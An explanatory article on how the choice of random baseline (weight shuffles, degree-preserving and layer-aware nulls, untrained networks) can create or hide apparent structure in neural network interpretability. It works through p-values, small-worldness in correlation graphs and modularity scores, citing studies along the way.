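# How the choice of random baseline creates or hides structure in neural network interpretability

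## What a null model is and how it enters a claim about a network

An artificial neural network is a collection of simple computing units, or neurons, joined by numerical weights that training adjusts until the network performs its task. Interpretability research tries to make sense of the trained weights and the activity they produce. Many of its findings are comparisons with chance, such as that a network splits into modules more cleanly, or that two networks resemble each other more closely, than chance would produce. Researchers decide what counts as chance when they choose a null model, which is a randomised version of the network, the dataset or the analysis that keeps chosen properties and destroys the others. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, an essay on the method's use in ecology, describes it as a model that deliberately excludes the mechanism under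 test. If the pattern still appears in the randomised version, the mechanism isn't needed to explain it. The same network can look highly structured against one null model and ordinary against another.

### From a trained network to something measurable

To compare a network with chance, researchers first have to represent it numerically. One way is to draw it as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made each neuron a node and each weight a link, with the weight's absolute value as the link's strength. Links run only between neighbouring layers, because signals in these networks pass from one layer to the next. For convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters, they used channels as nodes and summed the absolute values of the filter entries that connect one channel to another.

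Converting a neural network into a graph of absolute weights drops the constants that neurons add to their inputs. It also drops the sign of every weight, so a link that excites the next neuron looks the same as one that suppresses it. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) kept the signs in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*. They treated each layer as a bipartite graph (two sets of nodes, with links only from one set to the other) and gave every neuron separate positive and negative totals. In network science, the number of a node's links is its degree and the sum of their weights is its strength, though Filan and colleagues use "degree" for the sum. Jankowski and colleagues then scrambled small trained image classifiers in seven ways and measured how accurate each remained. Accuracy stayed high only where the scrambling preserved the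 distributions of positive and negative degrees and left each link with its original sign. A graph of absolute weights therefore omits a property on which these networks' performance depends.

The other common object is a table of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. To make it, a researcher feeds many inputs through the network and records how strongly each unit responds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, uses a small table of activations from the language model BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged over the words of each sentence. Claims about such a table may concern correlations between its columns or how well its rows predict a label. The table depends on both the inputs and the weights, so a researcher can randomise either.

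### The four parts of the claim

Every claim that something occurs "more than chance" needs an object, a test statistic, a randomised ensemble and a comparison. The test statistic is a single number computed from the object. The ensemble is a collection of randomised versions of the object, and the researcher computes the same statistic for each one. The comparison shows where the real value falls among the random ones.

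Filan and colleagues studied the graph of a network's absolute weights. They used an algorithm to divide the graph into 12 groups, then computed the normalised cut, or n-cut. This is the weight of the links leaving each group divided by the summed strengths of the group's nodes, added up over all groups. A low n-cut means that most of the weight stays inside groups. To create an ensemble of random networks, they randomly shuffled the entries of each layer's weight matrix 50 times and clustered each shuffled network afresh. Repeating the clustering matters because the algorithm searches for the best groups in any graph, even a random one, and the trained network's n-cut alone would include the benefit of that search.

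Two numbers usually express the comparison. The z-score counts how many standard deviations separate the real value from the average random one:

z = (real value − mean of the null values) / standard deviation of the null values

Suppose, with invented figures, that a trained network has an n-cut of 9.0 and its shuffles average 9.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, giving a z-score of −3. A much smaller difference could give the same z-score if the shuffles varied less. This often happens in large networks, because a statistic that sums over many links changes little from one shuffle to the next. The raw difference is therefore worth reading alongside the z-score.

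The empirical p-value uses only the ranking. With K randomised versions,

p = (1 + number of null values at least as extreme as the real one) / (K + 1)

The added ones follow from a short argument that Phipson and Smyth (2010) set out for geneticists in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the real network were one more draw from the ensemble, it would be equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(K + 1), its chance of coming first or second would be 2/(K + 1), and so on. Many genetics programs instead divided the number of extreme null values by K, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. With 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing would change those zeros. Anyone who tests thousands of neurons one by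 one runs the same risk.

Fifty shuffles therefore cannot give a p-value below 1/51, or about 0.02, however cleanly the network divides. A network that beats 99 out of 100 shuffles gets 2/101, almost the same value. The shortcut formula is too lenient in this range. With 50 shuffles and a threshold of 0.02, it would produce a false finding in 2 out of 51 cases where there is no real effect, nearly twice the intended rate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the corrected formula for interpretability and points out that it is valid for any number of draws. More draws only lower the smallest possible p-value, which is about 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100.

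A small p-value means that this particular ensemble rarely produces a value like the real one. It does not identify which property of the real network causes the difference, and if all the shuffles come from one trained network, it gives no information about the results of another training run.

### What each null model keeps

The null models in use differ mainly in how much of the original they leave standing.

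| Null model | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi graph | Number of nodes, density of links | Layers, weights, all differences between neurons beyond accident |
| Weight shuffle | Each layer's collection of weights, zeros included | Which neurons the large weights join, and each neuron's total |
| Degree- or strength-preserving null | Each node's number of links or, in stricter versions, its summed weight as well | Which node links to which |
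| Layer-aware null | The rule that links run only where the architecture allows | The placement of links within that rule |
| Untrained weights | Architecture, real inputs | Everything training did, including changes in the size of the weights |
| Re-randomised weights with matched variance | Architecture, real inputs, mean and variance of each weight matrix | The learned arrangement of the weights |
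| Noise inputs | The trained weights | The regularities of real data |
| Permuted pairings | Two sets of measurements, each intact | The correspondence between them |

A null can be both layer-aware and degree-preserving, like the one Barber (2007) built in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*. For two layers with m links between them, this null expects k × d / m links between a neuron with k links in one layer and a neuron with d links in the other, and zero links between neurons in the same layer. The usual degree-preserving null expects some links within a layer, where none can exist, so it penalizes any grouping that places two neurons from one layer together for the missing links. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) describes the opposite error, in which a null that ignores a basic constraint on the system can be "excessively lenient". The direction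 of the error depends on which constraint the null ignores and which statistic is used.

Keeping strengths is harder than keeping degrees, because weights vary continuously. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) describes a procedure that rewires the links and then reassigns the original weights to match the original strengths approximately. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026), a study of brain wiring, compares two such methods on adult brains. One reproduced the strengths to 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect match. The other, a quicker method that sorts weights by the strengths of the nodes they join, reached only 0.876. A null model's label is a poor guide to what the model preserved, but measuring this takes little effort.

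A whole network can be randomised in several ways that may give different results, so choosing a null for it takes the same care as choosing one for a graph. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several such nulls on Pythia, a family of language models. Their untrained null used Pythia's published weights from before training began. For the re-randomised null, they replaced trained matrices with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. One version replaced every matrix, and another kept the trained embeddings, the matrices that convert words to vectors and back. For the noise control, they kept the trained model but gave it a fresh random vector at every position, so that a word never had the same vector twice. On their measures, which concerned sparse autoencoders (a tool for splitting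 activations into simpler features), the re-randomised networks came closer to the trained one than the untrained network did. They suspect this is because re-randomising preserved the size of the weights, which training can change a great deal.

Permuting pairings is the oldest method in the table. To test whether activations carry information about a label, researchers shuffle the labels among the inputs and repeat the analysis. Shuffling leaves the activations and the set of labels unchanged and breaks only the link between them.

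### One matrix against two baselines

Four weights are enough to show how a verdict can flip. Let neurons A and B in one layer feed neurons C and D in the next:

| | to C | to D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| from B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 16 |

A baseline that keeps only the total weight of 16 and spreads it evenly puts 4 on every link. The link from A to C is 5 above this baseline. If we group A with C and B with D, 10 of the 16 units of weight fall inside the groups, compared with 8 in the baseline, so the network looks modular.

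The next null model also keeps the row and column totals. It uses Barber's formula with weights in place of counts, so the expected weight from A to C is 12 × 12 / 16 = 9. The expected weights from A to D and from B to C are both 12 × 4 / 16 = 3, and from B to D it is 4 × 4 / 16 = 1. These all equal the real weights, so the excess is zero both on the top link and inside the groups. The weights differ only because A sends stronger links than B and C receives stronger links than D.

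Shuffling the weights gives the same average as the even spread, with a mean of 4 at each position. But the standard deviation is 3, so the 9 on the link from A to C has a z of only 1.7, and a quarter of the shuffles put the 9 there. The excess of 5 is large for such a small matrix but still far from significant.

### Manufactured and erased structure

A baseline creates false structure when it omits a trivial property that raises the test statistic by itself. For example, comparing the matrix with an even spread would make A and C look like a module, even though the totals of the two neurons account for the whole effect. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* calls such baselines strawman models and argues that a new feature that restates known facts will almost always pass a test against a model without those facts. Its toy example is "cosmicity", the resemblance of a brain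 to the universe. Brains would score high on cosmicity against any null model that lacks the known structure of neural circuits. The article estimates that circular tests of this sort affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies in a decade. It gives no such estimate for artificial networks, but the same statistical error can occur there.

A baseline hides structure when it already contains the property being tested. Suppose the question were whether training concentrates weight on a few dominant neurons. In the matrix it clearly has, since A sends three times as much weight as B. But the baseline with fixed totals preserves that inequality in every randomised copy, so the measured excess is zero. At the extreme, a null model that preserves everything about a network can only reproduce that network, so every null value ties with the real one and p equals 1. Null models that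 are very strict but stop short of this extreme have a milder problem. *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024) notes that they narrow the space of graphs so far that the results may not generalise.

Ecologists ran into both errors decades ago, when they argued over whether competition affects which species share an island. Gotelli reports their names for these errors. The "Narcissus effect" occurs when a null model already contains the effect it is meant to detect, and the "Jack Horner effect" occurs when a null model tends to find patterns in random data. He also describes a case much like that of the four weights. Plots of species by body size and population size have an empty corner, because few large species are numerous. The gap looks significant when compared with an even scatter of points. It may no longer look significant when compared with plots that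 reshuffle the two measurements among the species, because few species are large and few are very numerous, so few would be both by chance.

The even scatter and the reshuffled one are both legitimate baselines because they answer different questions, and the same is true of the even spread and the fixed totals. Comparing the weights with an even spread shows that they are uneven. Comparing them with the fixed-totals baseline shows that no particular neurons connect more strongly than their totals imply. Which properties count as trivial depends on the claim, so a researcher cannot choose a baseline before stating the claim. Gotelli writes that the null hypothesis is that a community's structure is random with respect to the mechanism being tested, never that the community has no structure.

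The same split appears in real networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a label from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by wide margins at every layer of trained BERT. However, the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights at any layer, although the gap widened in the later layers. The experiment shows that the activations carry information about sentiment, but it gives much weaker evidence that training put it there.

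## Small-worldness, and why correlation graphs nearly always show it

In a small-world network, the neighbours of a node tend to be neighbours of one another, as a person's friends often know each other, yet a short chain of links joins almost any two nodes. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced the idea in 1998. Neuroscientists have since reported small-world structure in brains, which is why researchers looked for it in artificial networks. Whether a network counts as a small world depends on the random graph it is compared with, and when the links stand for correlations, the usual random graph makes nearly any system look like one.

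### Clustering, path length and σ

A node with k neighbours has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours, and its clustering coefficient is the fraction of those pairs that are linked, each forming a triangle with the node. The graph's clustering coefficient C is the average over all nodes. The path length L is the smallest number of links between two nodes, averaged over all pairs.

Both numbers depend heavily on how many nodes and links a graph has. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with N nodes and density p, every pair has the same chance p of a link, including pairs that share a neighbour, so C ≈ p. Paths are short, with L ≈ ln N / ln⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node. *Topology-Dependent Emergence of Polychronous Neuronal Groups* (2026), a study of spiking neurons, gives both approximations and describes the Watts–Strogatz model. The model starts from a ring in which each node links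 to its nearest neighbours, which gives many triangles and long paths, and then rewires links at random. Once 1% to 10% of the links have been rewired, they create enough shortcuts to bring L close to its value in a random graph, while most of the triangles remain.

The small-world coefficient puts the two comparisons into one number:

σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

A network is usually called a small world if σ > 1. This rule is lenient, because the original idea was that C should be much larger than its random value, but a graph with only slightly more triangles than chance also passes. σ also depends on density. Since C cannot exceed 1, C / C_rand can reach 40 in a graph with 2.5% of the possible links but only 10 in a graph with 10% of them.

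### Layered networks have no triangles

The small-world measure σ is uninformative on the graph of a feedforward network's weights. Links run only between adjacent layers, so a neuron in layer 3 has neighbours only in layers 2 and 4, and no two of those neighbours are linked. The clustering coefficient C is therefore zero whatever the network has learned, and σ is also zero when the random baseline ignores layers. A baseline that preserves the layers has no triangles either, which makes σ undefined (0/0).

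An early dispute was about this. In *Fastest Learning in Small-World Neural Networks* (2004), Simard, Nadeau and Kröger cut random links in feedforward networks and reconnected them between random pairs of neurons, some in distant layers. They reported a small-world regime after a moderate number of rewirings, about 20 in a network with 25 neurons and 100 links. Networks near that regime mostly learned random patterns with less error than the original network or a thoroughly rewired one. Because rewiring can leave neurons unconnected, they replaced C with D_local, a length that behaves like 1/C, and L with D_global, a length that behaves like L. Both should be small in a small-world network.

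D_local measures how closely a neuron's neighbours connect among themselves. Simard and colleagues also counted all the neurons in the same layer as neighbours, although no link joins them in the original network. In the unrewired network, a neuron's true neighbours have no links among themselves, so D_local is infinite. Adding the rest of the layer makes the group densely connected, because each added neuron links to all the true neighbours. Guo (2010), in *Comment on "Fastest learning in small-world neural networks"*, repeated the calculation with the standard definition on four networks of 25 to 120 neurons, using 100 random rewirings at each step. The two lengths were never both small at the same step. In Guo's training runs, some rewiring still worked better than none, but the best amount depended on the training patterns and on which links were drawn. Shortcuts may well help such networks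 learn, but the evidence for a special small-world regime no longer holds.

### The functional-network study

Later researchers avoided the missing triangles by using functional networks, where a link represents a correlation between the activity of two units, so neurons in the same layer or in distant layers can be linked. In *Functional Network*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022) built such graphs for image classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons. The classifiers learned handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

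For each trained network, they recorded every hidden neuron's output on every image in a dataset. They computed the Pearson correlation between each pair of neurons and took its absolute value as the strength of the link. This links every pair of neurons, so they had to discard most of the links. They first kept the maximum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n neurons with the greatest total strength. Then they added the strongest remaining links until the graph held 2.5% of all possible links. The tree ensures a path between any two neurons, so L is always defined.

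Zhang and colleagues tested 120 networks, ten for each of four architectures on each of three datasets. The small-worldness coefficient σ was between 3.0 and 5.0 for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and between 1.6 and 2.6 for those trained on Fashion-MNIST. It always exceeded 1 and did not rise in proportion to width or depth. They concluded that these networks have a brain-like functional organisation that improves information transmission and ensures "optimal model performance".

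These values make the graphs look more strongly structured than they are. The smallest network had 400 hidden neurons, so its graph kept about 2,000 links, or ten per neuron. An Erdős–Rényi graph of that size has C ≈ 0.025 and L ≈ 2.6. If the correlation graph had paths of the same length, a σ of 4 would require a C of only 0.10. One in ten pairs of a neuron's neighbours would then be linked, compared with one in forty in the random graph.

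Zhang and colleagues compared their correlation graphs with an "equivalent random network" but do not specify its type. They tested no untrained networks, so the study shows that trained classifiers produce correlation graphs with more triangles than a random graph, but not whether the same classifiers did so before training.

Another of the study's comparisons is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't use a random graph. At equal density, networks trained with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) had higher C and L than plain ones, and networks trained with batch normalisation (which rescales each neuron's inputs) had lower values of both. But inferring "functional specialisation" from higher clustering still requires an explanation of where the triangles come from.

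### Why correlated units form triangles

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, a link from X to Y and another from Y to Z carry no information about X and Z. Correlations are different, as Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, pointed out. If X and Y have a strong positive correlation, and so do Y and Z, then X and Z must correlate positively too. The exact condition is

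ρ_XY² + ρ_YZ² > 1 forces ρ_XZ > 0

It follows from a limit that every set of three correlations has to respect:

ρ_XZ ≥ ρ_XY ρ_YZ − √((1 − ρ_XY²)(1 − ρ_YZ²))

If X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, and so do Y and Z, the correlation between X and Z must be at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If the first two correlations are 0.6, the third doesn't have to be positive, but it often will be. For example, if X and Z are related only through their linear dependence on Y, their correlation is the product, 0.36. Hlinka and colleagues call this partial transitivity. Taking absolute values, as Zhang and colleagues did, does not avoid it, because when two correlations are strong, whatever their signs, the third still cannot be zero.

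Geometry also explains why correlation graphs look small-world. *Introduction to correlation networks*, a review by Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), treats each unit's standardised record as a point in space, with a squared distance of 2 − 2ρ between two points. Keeping only the strongest positive correlations links the points that lie closest together, and two points close to a third are usually close to each other. In a flat plane where every point links to all others within a fixed distance, about 59% of a point's neighbour pairs share a link, however sparse the graph is. The share is smaller in higher dimensions. Clustering falls as an Erdős–Rényi graph gets sparser but persists in a graph of near neighbours, so a stricter threshold tends to raise σ. Masuda and colleagues note that thresholding produces high clustering even when the original data are random and independent. The results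 of *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026), which added a rule based on the Game of Life to image classifiers, hint at the same geometry. The graph of co-active hidden units differed from an Erdős–Rényi graph, and its largest connected piece grew in steps, as in a spatial graph.

Hlinka and colleagues showed the size of the effect with a simulation. They linked each pair of 100 units with probability 0.1. At each time step, a unit's new value was a weighted sum of its own previous value and those of its linked units, plus noise. After 300 steps, they correlated the units' values over time and kept as many of the strongest correlations as there were real links.

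| | Real random wiring | Correlation graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering C | 0.108 | 0.236 | 2.18 |
| Path length L | 2.157 | 2.308 | 1.07 |

Dividing the ratios gives σ = 2.04, so by the usual rule this system is a small world. But its wiring is an Erdős–Rényi graph, and the extra triangles appeared only when the researchers built the graph from correlations instead of wires.

They then varied the number of units, the density of the wiring, the strength of the coupling and the threshold. To exclude sampling error, they used the exact correlations that infinitely long records would give. For the vast majority of settings, σ exceeded 1 in all 20 runs, and the largest values were in the hundreds. Some of these graphs were disconnected, which makes L hard to interpret, but σ reached about 10 even among connected graphs. The effect nearly disappeared only when the correlation graph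 and the wiring had the same density and that density was about 3% or less. Zhang and colleagues measured σ between 1.6 and 5.0, which is well within the range that random wiring can produce.

A different mechanism gives a similar result. In *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave every pair of nodes a normally distributed value, allowed correlations between pairs that share a node, and linked the pairs whose value passed a threshold. The graphs had short paths, a few nodes with very many links, and far more triangles than Erdős–Rényi graphs, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Cantwell and colleagues consider these features no more surprising than a bell curve in ordinary data. The model is limited as an explanation of functional networks because its clustering coefficient shrinks towards zero as the network grows,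 and because it does not apply directly to correlation matrices, which must obey constraints that the model leaves out.

The two mechanisms need different baselines. In the model of Cantwell and colleagues, each node has its own propensity to form links, and the links are independent once the propensities are fixed. The triangles come from the well-connected nodes, so a degree-preserving null should account for most of them. That null does not fully account for the effect of transitivity. When Hlinka and colleagues switched to it, σ was less inflated but still inflated.

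The simulated units were linear and produced time series, whereas an image classifier's neurons are nonlinear and their correlations are computed over images. Hlinka and colleagues conjecture that neither difference matters much, because the limit on three correlations holds for any variables. Another reason to expect clustering in a classifier is that all the neurons in its first hidden layer receive the same pixels, and the pixels of real images are strongly correlated.

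### What would test the claim

The most direct test is to build correlation graphs from untrained networks with the same architectures, using the same images and the same 2.5% density, and compare C, L and σ with the trained values. If the untrained networks also scored between 1.6 and 5.0, the small-worldness would come from the images, the architecture and the thresholding, and it could not explain why trained networks perform well. A lower score would mean that training adds clustering, and the gap would measure how much. The untrained networks might even score higher, since neurons with random weights can be very redundant when they receive the same pixels. Training would then have made the networks less small-world, contrary to the brain-like reading.

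*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) describes a correlation graph that expanded during roughly the first hundred training steps and later contracted into a smaller, more compact one. Comparing only the first and last steps would miss most of these changes.

A different test would compare the real graph with graphs built from surrogate data, meaning artificial activations that imitate chosen statistics of the real ones. Hlinka and colleagues warn against surrogates in which every unit is independent, because a higher σ than theirs shows only that the real units depend on one another somehow. Surrogates with exactly the real correlation matrix don't help either, because they reproduce the real graph. Useful surrogates match the overall strength and spread of the correlations but scramble which neurons correlate with which. If the real σ fell within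 the range of these surrogates, any system with correlations this strong would be a small world, and the finding would show only that neurons correlate. If the real σ fell above that range, the arrangement of the correlations would have structure beyond what transitivity produces, but the test would not show that training caused it.

Hlinka and colleagues consider the right null model for brains and climates an open problem, because the size of the bias depends on the underlying wiring, which researchers usually don't know. This is hardly an obstacle for artificial networks, where every weight is known and running the same analysis with random weights takes little compute. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) still builds a graph from the same absolute correlations between neurons.

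Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, come closer to a proper test. Their graphs link the attention heads of a language model, the components that relate words to one another, when two heads respond similarly across a set of questions. They use a degree-preserving null and replace path length with efficiency, which is one divided by the distance between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. Across the training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the resulting small-world index generally rose as the model's error on a reasoning benchmark fell. Models with lower error also tended to have a higher index.

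A trend across checkpoints is better evidence than a single value above 1, because the graph is built the same way each time. But the degree-preserving null does not control for transitivity, so a general rise in similarity between heads could move the index by itself, and much else changes during training. Huang and colleagues also used scores from the graph to decide which heads to prune lightly, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was up to 20% lower than with competing methods. This result gives a practical reason to think the graph holds information about which heads matter, and it would do so even if the small-world index were no higher than chance.

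### Recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, any hidden unit can feed into any other at each time step, so a graph of the weights themselves can contain triangles, and σ can be computed without correlations. The baseline is still a problem because many of these studies assign the units positions in space and penalize long connections. A graph of mostly short links has many triangles for the same geometric reason as before.

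Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues trained eleven variants of a recurrent network on three decision tasks in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026). Some variants began with weights based on recordings from mouse visual cortex. In some, training penalized links between distant units, and in some of those the penalty also grew with communicability, a measure of how many routes, direct and indirect, join two units. To compute σ, Shakiba and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of the weights and compared the resulting graph with 1,000 random binary graphs. σ was about 1.5 to 2.5 in the four variants whose penalty multiplied distance by communicability, and close to 1 in the others.

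The accuracy figures make it hard to credit small-world wiring with the networks' success. One of the four small-world variants, which used an artificial grid and no cortical data, stayed near 50% accuracy, about chance, on two of the three tasks. A variant that was not small-world (σ near 1) was among the most accurate on all three. The triangles most likely come from the penalty. Comparing the networks with random binary graphs cannot confirm this, because those graphs include neither the penalty nor the units' positions. Training the same penalised networks on shuffled answers would show whether learning the task contributes to σ.

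In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) let neuron positions change during training. Their networks classify spoken digits, and the distance between two neurons sets the delay of the signal between them. They compared unweighted graphs with random graphs of the same density, and weighted graphs with shuffled weights. Their test for a small world was stricter than σ > 1, because clustering also had to exceed its random value and path length had to stay close to its random value. In networks trained under a penalty on large weights, path length fell well below its random value, which raises σ, so Mészáros and colleagues did not classify these networks as small worlds.

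Mészáros and colleagues did use the term "small-world" for networks trained without the penalty, after removing up to 30% of the connections, longest first. Clustering rose faster in these networks than in networks whose delays weren't tied to any geometry. But removing the longest links from any set of points in a plane leaves near neighbours connected, so some of the increase would occur wherever the neurons were. Mészáros and colleagues considered a comparison with fixed random delays but left it out of their accuracy tests because it was unclear how to choose the delays. The small-world claim lacks a baseline network with randomly placed neurons and the same share of its longest links removed.

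## Modularity scores of graphs that have no modules

A module is a group of nodes that connect strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the graph. The usual score for a division into modules is modularity, or Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. Q has a null model built into it, but a high score alone doesn't show that a graph is more modular than a random graph. Random graphs, trees and chains can all score highly, and so can a stack of neural network layers that has learned nothing.

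### What Q compares

Q is the share of link weight that lies inside groups, minus the share expected there:

Q = (1/2m) Σ_ij [A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m] δ(c_i, c_j)

A_ij is the weight of the link between nodes i and j, k_i is the strength of node i, and m is the total weight of all links. The factor δ is 1 if both nodes belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The term k_i k_j / 2m is approximately the weight we would expect between i and j if we cut every link in half and rejoined the halves at random. Node i has k_i halves, and each meets one of node j's with probability about k_j / 2m.

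Adding up the terms group by group gives a form that is easier to use by hand:

Q = Σ_c [w_c / m − (K_c / 2m)²]

Here w_c is the weight inside group c and K_c is the summed strength of its nodes. A group with half of the total strength would be expected to contain a quarter of the total weight by chance. Q is 0 when every node is in one group, and it is below 1 for every division.

The expected share is an average for a grouping fixed in advance, but researchers search for the grouping with the highest Q. In a random graph, this search finds accidental concentrations of links. To judge the result, researchers therefore need a second null, an ensemble of random graphs on which they repeat the search, as Filan and colleagues did with the n-cut. *Community detection in network neuroscience* distinguishes the null used to calculate Q from the null used to judge the result, and the two need not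 be the same model. For the second comparison, McDiarmid and Skerman (2018), in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, set the minimum standard that a division should score higher than the best one typically found in an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density.

### High scores from random graphs and trees

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) shows how much searching for the best division can raise Q. One example is a random graph with 200 nodes, a link probability of 0.02 and about 400 links. If we divide it at random into seven equal groups, each group contains about 8 links. But there are so many possible divisions that one with about 36 links per group typically exists. Its groups hold about 252 of the 400 links, or 63%, against an expected 14%, so Q is about 0.49.

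For a random graph with S nodes and link probability p, they proposed this formula for the highest Q:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) (2/pS)^(2/3)

Guimerà and colleagues' formula gives 0.54 for the example. They chose it as the simplest expression that agreed with two limiting cases, rather than deriving it in full. Two years later, Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, used results from the physics of disordered magnets to predict 0.97 √((1 − p)/pS), which gives 0.48. McDiarmid and Skerman then proved that the highest Q shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the average degree, which confirms the second formula's rate and rules out the first formula's exponent of 2/3. Sparse random graphs still score highly. The highest Q is close to 1 when nodes average one link or fewer, and it falls towards 0 as the average degree grows without limit.

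*Communities and bottlenecks* (Bagrow, 2012) notes that researchers sometimes treat a Q above 0.25 or 0.3 as a sign of modules. By Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, a large random graph has a Q above 0.3 whenever its nodes average ten links or fewer.

Trees score highly for a different reason, which is that they have bottlenecks, places where few links join one part of the graph to another. The parts themselves are sparse. A tree has no loops, so any connected piece with n nodes has exactly n − 1 links, the fewest possible, and pieces of the same size are equally dense. Bagrow considered a regular tree whose root has eleven branches and whose other nodes each have ten children, down to the fourth generation. Cutting off the eleven branches removes only 11 of its 12,221 links. Nearly all the links then lie inside groups, compared with an expected share of about 1/11, so Q is 0.91. Random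 trees reached 0.98.

Bagrow also tested each group separately, by checking whether its least connected member had more links into the group than random placement would give. The branches of the regular tree passed even though they were no denser than any other part of the tree, so a significant group need not be unusually dense. In a nearly tree-like network of 133,319 mathematicians and their students, the best division had a Q of 0.95, but only about 2.4% of its groups passed, so a high Q did not mean that its groups were significant.

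### Describing a graph and inferring its groups

Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, argues that maximising Q describes a graph but does not infer how it arose. In one demonstration, he generated random graphs with 1,000 nodes and five links per node, and the search found 15 apparently clear groups. These groups accurately describe where the links are, since far more fall inside them than the roughly one in fifteen expected by chance, but they are wrong as an explanation, since two nodes in the same group were no more likely to connect than any other two. Peixoto also compared 263 real networks with randomised versions that kept every node's degree, and found that the number of groups in the real networks correlated strongly with the number in the randomised ones.

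Maximising Q can also miss real groups. In a graph with 30 planted groups, it found only 18 because it merged several pairs. Peixoto recommends fitting a stochastic block model, in which the chance of a link between two nodes depends on their groups. With suitable Bayesian methods, the fit adds groups only when the data justify them, and it puts all the nodes of a fully random graph in one group.

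Description is enough for some purposes. An engineer who wants to split a network across several chips needs a division that few links cross, whether or not it arose by chance. Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework*, defend the method as a tool for exploring brain networks. They accept that it always returns communities, even where none exist, but value the freedom to change the null model in Q to suit the question. Such exploration can suggest hypotheses to test later.

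Inference with block models has its own difficulties. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset (2018), in *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure*, ran 16 methods on 572 real networks and scored how well the groups predicted links that they had removed. Methods based on block models tended to do best, but none was best on every network. Arthur (2026), in *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble*, examines friendships in a karate club that later split over a conflict. The most probable block model has only one group, yet none of 1,000 random networks with the same degrees on average had as strong a two-way division as the club.

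Arthur's test repeats the search on every random network, but it replaces Q with a score that divides each group's excess by its standard deviation. A significant overall score does not make each group significant, so he also allows nodes to remain outside every group. Peixoto had given the example of a random graph with a planted group of a few nodes all linked to one another, where maximising Q finds spurious groups as well as the planted one. When Arthur searched for a single group and left the other nodes unassigned, he recovered only the planted nodes.

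A description of a neural network's graph may be enough to decide where to cut the model or which neurons to inspect first. The claim that training organised the network into modules is an inference, and a high Q gives little support for it unless it is compared with the values from a suitable random ensemble.

### Six layers that have learned nothing

The expected share inside Q causes a further problem in layered networks that does not depend on chance. Suppose a network has six layers of equal width, with every neuron linked to every neuron in the next layer and all weights equal. If the total weight between each pair of adjacent layers is 1, then m = 5. The first and last layers each have a strength of 1 and the four middle layers each have a strength of 2, for a total of 10, or 2m.

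Cutting the network between layers 3 and 4 leaves four of the five units of weight inside the groups, a share of 4/5. Each group has a strength of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, half of the total, so the expected share is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. Q is therefore 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, which reaches the rule-of-thumb threshold even though the network has no preferred connections.

A layer-aware null spreads the same total weight evenly over the links the architecture allows. This reproduces the real network, so Q is 0 for every division.

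| Location of the weight | Real share | Usual null | Layer-aware null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the two groups | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Between layers 3 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Between other layers in different groups | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Q | | 0.30 | 0 |

The third row shows where the false score comes from. The usual null places 42% of the weight on links that cannot exist, such as those from layer 1 to layer 6. Because the network lacks these links, its two halves look unusually separate. Impossible links within a layer lower a grouping's Q, as in Barber's two-layer case, but in a deeper network the impossible links between distant layers can outweigh this effect and raise Q.

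The false score grows with depth. With L sets of connections between layers, cutting the stack into r groups of similar strength gives

Q ≈ 1 − (r − 1)/L − 1/r

and the best r is close to √L. Guimerà and colleagues found almost the same expression for a simple chain of nodes, which reaches a Q of 0.80 with 100 nodes. A network of 50 equal layers has L = 49, and seven groups give it a Q of about 0.73. Width makes no difference to this result, whereas the accidental modularity of a random graph shrinks as its nodes gain links. In large, densely connected networks, the layers are therefore likely to be a bigger source of false modularity than chance.

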